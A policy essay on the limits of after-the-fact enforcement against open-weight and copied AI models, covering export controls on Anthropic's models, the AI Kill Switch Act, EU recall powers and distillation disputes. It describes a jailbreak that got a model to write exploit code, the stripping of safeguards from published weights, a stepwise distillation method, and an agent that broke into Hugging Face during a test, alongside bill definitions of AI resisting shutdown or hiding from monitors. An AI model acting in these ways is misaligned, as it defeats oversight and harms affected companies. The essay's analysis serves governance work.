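# Whether After-the-Fact Enforcement Can Regulate Openly Released or Rapidly Copied AI Models

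## What after-the-fact enforcement is and what publishing model weights changes

Ex post enforcement is legal action that follows a release, a breach or a harm, such as an award of damages, a fine, a prosecution or an order to stop. Ex ante regulation requires a company to meet duties such as testing, filing, licensing or approval before it releases anything. Governments use both for most dangerous products and are now deciding how much of each to apply to AI models. This is harder for AI than for cars or medicines because many developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, copy and alter. A court can order a company to shut down a service, but it is much less clear what a court can do about a file that thousands of strangers already hold.

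Unpublished models raise a milder version of the same problem. Competitors often reach similar abilities within months, sometimes through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), so the ability may remain available even after an order against the first developer. A developer that expects competitors to catch up quickly also has less reason to hold back a release.

### What weights are and who controls them

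A trained AI model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights, however, is cheap because they are a file like any other. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer, and can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

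A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface and never receive the weights. Each request goes to the provider's machines, where software can check the account, screen the request, run the model, screen the answer and keep a record before returning anything to the user. The provider's control depends on requests passing through these machines. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the provider can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down.

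An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the recent example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually doesn't release the training data and code, and some licences forbid particular uses. The most important question for enforcement is whether outsiders hold the weights.

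| What the provider can do | While it alone runs the model | Once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It can record requests and look for patterns of abuse | It sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Refuse | Filters around the model can block a request or an answer | Holders can leave out the filters and train away the model's own refusals |
| Suspend | It can close a user's account | Holders need no account |
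| Patch | One update reaches every user | Holders decide whether to install the update |
| Switch off | Access ends for everyone | Only the provider's own service ends |

A developer that publishes a model's weights may also host the model. It keeps these powers over its own service, but not over anyone else's copy.

A developer cannot close a model again after publishing its weights, though it can open a closed model at any time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their view is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button".

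The table somewhat simplifies the contrast between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer that hosts a model can still lose control of it. Tse and colleagues note that some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which customers can use to override safety training. Thieves could also take a hosted model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Publishing weights does not immediately let everyone use or modify a model, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced groups. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not have removed them themselves.

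Publishing a model's weights means losing control over it, but it also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, small firms can build on it, and a hospital or ministry can run it without sending sensitive data to another company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic study of release decisions, lists as an unresolved empirical question whether such gains in privacy, cost and independence justify giving up monitoring and the ability to recall the model.

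### The tools of ex post enforcement

Courts, regulators and prosecutors have five main tools after a model is released. A court can order the developer or another defendant to pay damages to the people harmed. A regulator or a court can impose a fine, which goes to the state. A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, with further penalties for disobedience. A recall order requires a company to take a product back or put it out of service. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, most obviously against a person who used a model to commit a crime.

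Recall is an awkward fit for software. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider or the end of its use, and defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A measure can meet either definition even if copies remain. *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provision does not distinguish between hosted and downloadable models, although a provider can comply far more fully when the model is hosted. From here on, "withdrawal" means ending access to a model that its developer has already released, which is broader and more demanding than the Act's definition.

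Ex post and ex ante regulation overlap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mostly ex ante. It requires developers of advanced models to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But it also sets up reporting of critical safety incidents, which happens only after something has gone wrong. A regulator that punishes a company for skipping a required test is enforcing an ex ante duty by ex post means, so doubts about whether penalties work can apply to both kinds of law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes a similar point about tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Liability compensates victims after the harm, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

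Ex post law has been the normal way to govern digital technology. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) recounts that since the 1990s, legislators have generally held providers of digital services liable only after a breach, for fear of stifling new products. The paper argues that the EU was wrong to move so far from that tradition and that liability should be the main instrument for regulating AI.

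Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic treatment of the choice between liability and safety regulation. It identifies four factors that decide which controls a risk better. The first is knowledge. If a company understands its product's dangers better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. The second and third factors, the chance that whoever caused the harm cannot pay for all of it and the chance that they are never sued, weaken liability. The fourth is administrative cost. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone. AI developers plausibly know more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability. Open release weakens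 the case for liability by increasing the number of people who can cause harm without ever being sued.

### Deterrence and withdrawal

After-the-fact enforcement can do two things about a dangerous model. It can deter developers and users with the prospect of a later penalty, or it can get the model withdrawn. Anthropic, a US developer, received a withdrawal order in June 2026.

A hypothetical case shows how a fine can deter some releases, while a withdrawal order cannot reverse a release. Suppose a statute fines a developer $200 million for releasing a model that writes working malware for hospital networks, and also lets a court order the model withdrawn. A large company expects to gain $50 million by publishing the weights of such a model and thinks it has an even chance of paying the fine. Its expected penalty is $100 million, so it doesn't release the model. A start-up with $3 million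 in the bank makes the same calculation, but it can lose at most $3 million, so it publishes. The court fines the start-up and orders withdrawal. The start-up deletes its download page and goes bankrupt, but 40,000 people still have the file.

So the statute deterred the large company, but the order had no effect on the copies of the start-up's model. If the start-up had hosted its model instead of publishing the weights, the fine would still have failed to deter it, but the order would have ended access within the hour.

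People who argue about open-weight models often confuse withdrawal with deterrence. Nobody can retrieve published weights, which is a strong reason to doubt that withdrawal would work. But the threat of a penalty might still have kept the developer from publishing them. Deterrence is, if anything, more important in this case, because its failure is permanent. Switching off a hosted model within a day of an order shows that withdrawal works for hosted models, but not that the next developer will be more careful.

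Withdrawal can also be partial. When repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, Bengio and colleagues consider the removal a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, though motivated people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. How much this helps depends on the harm. It may help a good deal against mass harassment, where the number of people misusing the model matters, but very little against an attack that needs only one capable group.

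### The sceptical argument

Several writers doubt that after-the-fact enforcement can control a model once its weights are public or rivals have copied its abilities. None of them makes the whole case, but their points combine into an argument with six premises.

1. Copies cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues state flatly that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a model after public release.

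2. Closed models are soon matched. Even if an order removes a hosted model completely, an open-weight model of similar ability follows. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes of a six-month window.

3. Penalties do not deter enough. A defendant may be judgment-proof, which means unable to pay the full damages a court might award, and a rich one may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so raising the maximum fine does little if companies expect to escape it.

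4. Wrongdoers cannot be found. A developer that has published its weights cannot watch their use or trace a misuse back to its source, and the person responsible may be anonymous or abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models among its research priorities, which suggests that investigators do not yet have adequate ones.

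5. Intermediaries can be bypassed. An intermediary is a business between developer and user, such as a repository, a cloud provider, an app store or a payment processor. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining levers after release, yet they also report that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Users who already have the file can avoid the platforms altogether.

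6. Competition punishes delay. A developer that waits for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Zhang cites competitive and geopolitical pressure as a reason a single developer will not hold back, and Curl and Rozenshtein describe the risk of a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety work that brings no market advantage.

The following sections test each premise. The permanence of copies and the speed of rivals count against withdrawal, while weak penalties, untraceable users and competitive pressure count against deterrence. To conclude that after-the-fact enforcement is useless, a sceptic needs both sets of premises and the claim about intermediaries, because pressure on repositories and cloud companies could limit the damage even if withdrawal and deterrence failed.

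Most of the premises also come in a strong and a weak form. If almost no wrongdoers could be found, after-the-fact enforcement would fail. It is easier to believe that investigators often fail to find them, which is also true of much ordinary crime. The premise about intermediaries is disputed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that wrongdoers could not necessarily get an outlawed model easily, because most people depend on repositories and cloud servers that a US ban can reach. On this view, a ban would push dangerous models into the same underground as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies do not go, and the real gap would be companies and facilities outside US jurisdiction.

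That gap should also trouble supporters of ex ante regulation. A country's licensing rule does not stop a developer abroad from publishing weights that anyone in the country can download. CEPS makes this complaint about the EU, even though EU rules already cover foreign providers on paper.

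## Ordering a model withdrawn after release

A provider can withdraw a hosted model after release because users never had a copy. The first premise of the sceptical argument, that nobody can recall copies of a released model, is therefore wrong for hosted models. The US government showed this in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

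Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

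Commerce required a licence only for foreign access, so Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone within hours. Anthropic also offered the models through other companies' clouds, and LBC, a British broadcaster, reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Hosting on several companies' clouds did not prevent the withdrawal, presumably because Anthropic knew each host and had a contract with it.

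The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both versions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ability that had alarmed the government was still available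 in other models after the order.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

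This withdrawal worked about as well as one can. The provider ended access within hours, fixed the reported flaw for every user and then restored the models. Because the provider could restore them, a mistaken order would have deprived customers of the models for about two and a half weeks, a large but temporary loss. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived, and neither the order nor the new classifier would have constrained anyone who kept a copy.

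The order was also crude. Although it concerned foreigners, it cut off Americans, and Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in July that Commerce had evaluated the risk itself. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required.

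### Whether access to a model is an export

Anthropic obeyed the order at once, but it is doubtful that Commerce had the legal power to issue it. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

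Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and did not say which military-intelligence uses it meant. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

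Even if those provisions cover the models, they apply only if someone exports something. The regulations count sending a controlled item abroad as an export. They also count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the server, and the user sees neither them nor the source code. Commerce's export bureau wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

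Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory turn access into something close to the technology itself. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version that runs, so the possibility of extracting a technology has not counted as releasing it.

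A different theory treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some AI outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls its backing novel and uncertain. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access. This is strong evidence for the sceptics, since the bill would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such access.

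On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The next developer to receive such a letter may fight it, so Anthropic's quick compliance is weak evidence that the government can always get a hosted model withdrawn this way.

Export law applies differently to downloadable models. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export rules developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Downloading a file of weights is such a transfer, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But the regulations also exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review raises this exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, though it would suit a developer that had posted its weights publicly much better. Commerce's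 legal case is therefore weakest for hosted models, where a withdrawal order works, and its case for weights is probably strong only until the developer publishes them.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit power to order shutdowns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

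- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or operates a larger system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

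The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition may exclude the developer of a new model, because a new model has no revenue from the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, Anthropic would not have been a covered company for Fable 5 in June 2026, since the model had been on sale for only three days. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating successive models as one technology or by changing the definition, which the bill requires it to update by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

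Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider including milder steps in its rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. This would partly address Rasser's complaint about blunt tools.

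An emergency order needs a "covered incident", which a company must report within 15 days of learning of it. The definition has four branches, all of which exclude events during red-teaming (controlled tests in which people try to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
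- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without authorisation.

The sponsors were clearly thinking more about AI systems that escape control than about people who misuse them. A model that hides one action from a monitor would meet the definition even if nobody was harmed. A criminal's jailbreak would probably meet it only after causing deaths or damage on the scale described in the second branch. The June jailbreak would almost certainly not have met it, because it was a tester's finding and not an incident.

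The bill may not cover even the event that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI could argue that the testing exclusion applied, but the government could answer that an attack on another company's computers is no longer a test.

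After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the department could order any proportionate action. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage data, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Anthropic had none of these procedures in June.

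The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying an emergency order could cost it nearly 15 times that much. For a company with 100 times the revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. That is still substantial, but a company that large could afford to pay it for a while if it thought the order was wrong.

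All of this assumes that the company can obey. The bill's list of access mechanisms covers services where the operator keeps the model, so a download page does not naturally belong on it. Lieu confirmed in an August television interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes the explanation that people take such models and "can change whatever it is they want". Lieu left open adding them to the bill's alert system later.

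The bill could still have some effect on models that anyone can download. It covers companies that operate a model even if they didn't develop it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an open-weight model would have to be able to switch off that service. A developer that published its weights and also ran a large hosted service would have the same duty for that service. Neither company could shut down copies that other people run, and someone running a copy without a hosted service or $500 million in revenue would have no duty under the bill.

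Homeland Security might try to go further by rule. The bill requires the department, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers make a model's weights available. If the department required developers of open-weight models to keep the ability to stop every copy, they could comply only by not publishing the weights. The rule would look like a power to act after an incident, but it would in effect ban open release. Congress ought to debate such a ban openly instead of leaving it to a definition.

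The bill is not law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu was pressing for passage before the Congress ended in January. He had just won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, which may help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

### The European power to have a model recalled

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the power to have a model withdrawn. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. For restriction, withdrawal and recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", although WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) expects the Commission to use them in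 serious cases.

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since 2 August 2026. The article is worded as a request, but the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Developers that release a model for free are also covered, because the Commission counts them as providers. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

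A recall of a hosted model would look much like what Anthropic did in June, limited to European users if the company could identify them. A recall of a downloaded file is harder to define. The Act defines recall for AI *systems*, but Article 93 applies the word to a *model* without defining it. Even if the same definition applies, returning a file is pointless if the holder keeps a copy, and only the holder can take the file out of service.

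A provider would probably delete its official download pages, ask repositories to remove copies, stop granting new licences and write to the business customers it knew about. A hospital that received such a letter would most likely stop using the model, but anonymous users would not receive one. The provider could reasonably say that it had taken every measure aimed at recall, and the Commission would have little ground for a fine even if thousands of copies were still running. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that legal duties may shift when someone else modifies a model, so the Commission might also have to pursue the modifiers separately.

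Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI. Once a model's weights are published, that description fits the Commission's powers to demand documents and impose fines better than its power to recall the model. The Commission seems to regard formal measures as a late resort. The CADE Project reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue and intensify.

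### What happened to withdrawn and leaked weights

Developers and repositories have tried several times to withdraw weights or restrict a model after people had copies. In the four best-known cases, the copies survived, for somewhat different reasons.

The first case began in June 2022, when the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. Bots running the model then posted thousands of messages on the same board. Hugging Face blocked downloads after AI researchers protested, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Copies soon appeared on the Internet Archive and on BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. The instructions for a popular program for running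 models at home listed where to find them. Getting the model now took an extra search, which was probably enough to put off people who were only curious.

In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan. Meta had a good legal claim, since it had not authorised the copying, and it sent GitHub a copyright notice that led to the removal of a tool for downloading the files. But BitTorrent has no central server that a court can order someone to shut down, and the weights kept circulating. Within days of the leak, a programmer released free software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. In July Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

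Microsoft's WizardLM-2 shows how quickly a released model can be copied. Microsoft researchers published the weights on 15 April 2024 and removed them within about a day, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and put them back on Hugging Face, and commercial services began offering the largest version to paying customers. Microsoft had less legal power than Meta because the researchers had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the work, so other people's copies remained lawful after the official page was deleted.

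At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try Google's models in a browser, and said it had intended Gemma for developers, not for consumers asking factual questions. Google did not try to withdraw the weights, which anyone could still download, and developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. Removing Gemma from AI Studio did prevent the most likely repetition of the harm, in which an ordinary person asks Gemma about a politician and believes the answer.

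These cases support the sceptics' premise about downloaded copies quite strongly. Neither a quick reaction nor a valid copyright claim helped. But the cases are an incomplete test, because no government ordered the removals, nobody faced prosecution for keeping a file, and the models were not dangerous enough for the police to put much effort into finding copies. A state that made it a crime to possess a particular model would surely reduce the number of people who kept it. It would still be unlikely to find every copy, since the weights fit on an ordinary portable drive and their owner can run the model offline.

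### What withdrawal still achieves

A withdrawal order can still do some good after publication. It ends the developer's hosted service, which may be the only version of a very large model that most people can afford to run. It also removes the official download page, so new users must find an unofficial copy and trust that nobody has tampered with it. Companies with lawyers and insurers will mostly stop using a model that a regulator has ordered withdrawn, particularly when a supported alternative exists.

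After withdrawal, the developer also stops correcting errors and adding features, so the surviving copies fall behind newer models. Hardly anyone would choose the leaked LLaMA weights today. How much this protects the public depends on the kind of danger. An old model that can find software flaws loses some of its value to criminals as companies fix those flaws. An old model that could explain how to make a pathogen would remain nearly as dangerous ten years later, because people would still be vulnerable to the pathogen.

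A withdrawal order affects users unevenly. A hospital or university is likely to obey a recall notice and suffer from the loss of support, while a fraudster will ignore the notice and may benefit when the developer stops issuing safety fixes. An order may therefore greatly reduce a model's total use but reduce its misuse much less, so a regulator that counted only downloads or active users would overestimate how much harm it had prevented.

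## How quickly a restricted model can be copied or matched

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves little if another company soon offers the same abilities. A rival can obtain the weights through theft or a leak, train its own model on the restricted model's answers (distillation), or develop similar abilities independently with its own data, computing power and ideas.

Anyone who gets a restricted model's weights has an exact copy the same day, as happened when Meta's first LLaMA models leaked, but has usually broken the law or a licence to get them. Developing a comparable model independently breaks neither, but may take many months and hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, is faster and cheaper than independent development. Its legality is unsettled, and most of the recent argument has been about it.

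### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as widely used and legitimate, since leading developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company that distils a competitor's model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It chooses the abilities it wants, such as writing code, and prepares a large and varied set of prompts that call for them.
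2. It sends the prompts to the competitor's model (the teacher) and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out.
3. It throws away bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model (the student) on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. Each round of training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer a little more probable.
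5. It tests the student, finds where it is still weak and collects more answers there.

The teacher model can also help without supplying answers for the student model to imitate. It can generate practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, and the student then learns from the grades.

Distillation produces a similar model rather than an identical file because the student never has access to the teacher's weights. The student starts from its own weights, often with a different size and design, and many different sets of weights can produce much the same answers. It also learns mainly what the prompts covered, so a student trained only on programming prompts will get better at programming without acquiring all of the teacher's medical knowledge. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to retain safeguards, which is plausible because a copier has no reason to collect refusals.

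So an investigator cannot prove distillation by comparing two files. The best evidence is usually in the teacher's logs, which the accuser holds.

### The disputes over Claude and Kimi K3

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation so far on 23 February 2026, alleging that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

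Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the account more credible than a bare accusation. But the post describes the evidence without reproducing the logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest because it competes with all three companies. It also used the findings to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

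In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) linked the White House memo to American companies' suspicions about thousands of fake accounts.

The argument became more specific in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's newest public model. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 and building an internal platform to distill American models. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post pointed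 to the same lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Moonshot had already denied the rumours on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with companies, told reporters that K3 improved because of original changes to its design and was not a distilled replica of an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) lists the changes Huang described, including a new training algorithm that supposedly gets as much from 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) as older methods get from 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking Moonshot for releasing open weights, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His concession is better evidence than Moonshot's denial because he works for a rival.

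After Kratsios's post, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied with a joke about the dates. The Chinese news report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from 华尔街见闻, quotes Xia as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and launching a frontier model in 15 days. But 1 July was the date Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the export controls. The model first went on sale on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch on 16 July, although the public could use it for only about 18 of those days.

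Even 37 days is too short to build a model of K3's size from nothing, so K3 cannot simply be a copy of Fable 5. The timing is weaker evidence against the claim that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude models. Developers first train a model on general text, which takes months, and then refine it on selected examples, which can take days or weeks. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the second stage, or used answers from earlier Claude models over a much longer period.

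The contribution might be small in volume. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. A small amount of well-chosen material can still improve a model a lot, particularly at long tasks and using software tools, which Anthropic listed among Moonshot's targets. Both sides may therefore be partly right, but nobody has published enough evidence to show how much Claude contributed to K3, or whether Fable 5 contributed at all.

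### Legal claims against a copier

The Trump administration calls distillation theft when it involves fraudulent accounts, evasion or a breach of an American company's terms, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American developers have a weaker legal case than the word "theft" suggests. They could bring four main kinds of claim in US courts, but all four work better against someone who stole a model's weights than against a company that collected the model's answers.

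Breach of contract is the most obvious claim against a distiller. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer that bought access through a reseller can deny having agreed to the terms. The provider would also have to show how much money it lost. In a 2024 case about scraping, the mass collection of web pages, a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's contract claim against the data company Bright Data, partly because X was trying to create a private version of copyright over other people's posts. A distiller could make a similar argument about answers that the provider doesn't own.

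Contracts protect the teacher's developer even less after someone publishes the student's weights, because people who download them have no agreement with that developer. Even a licence attached to the weights is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Trade secret law fits stolen weights best. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and weights on a guarded server are a clear example. Prosecutors can also use criminal law if the thief can be arrested. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing secret files about Google's AI computing systems.

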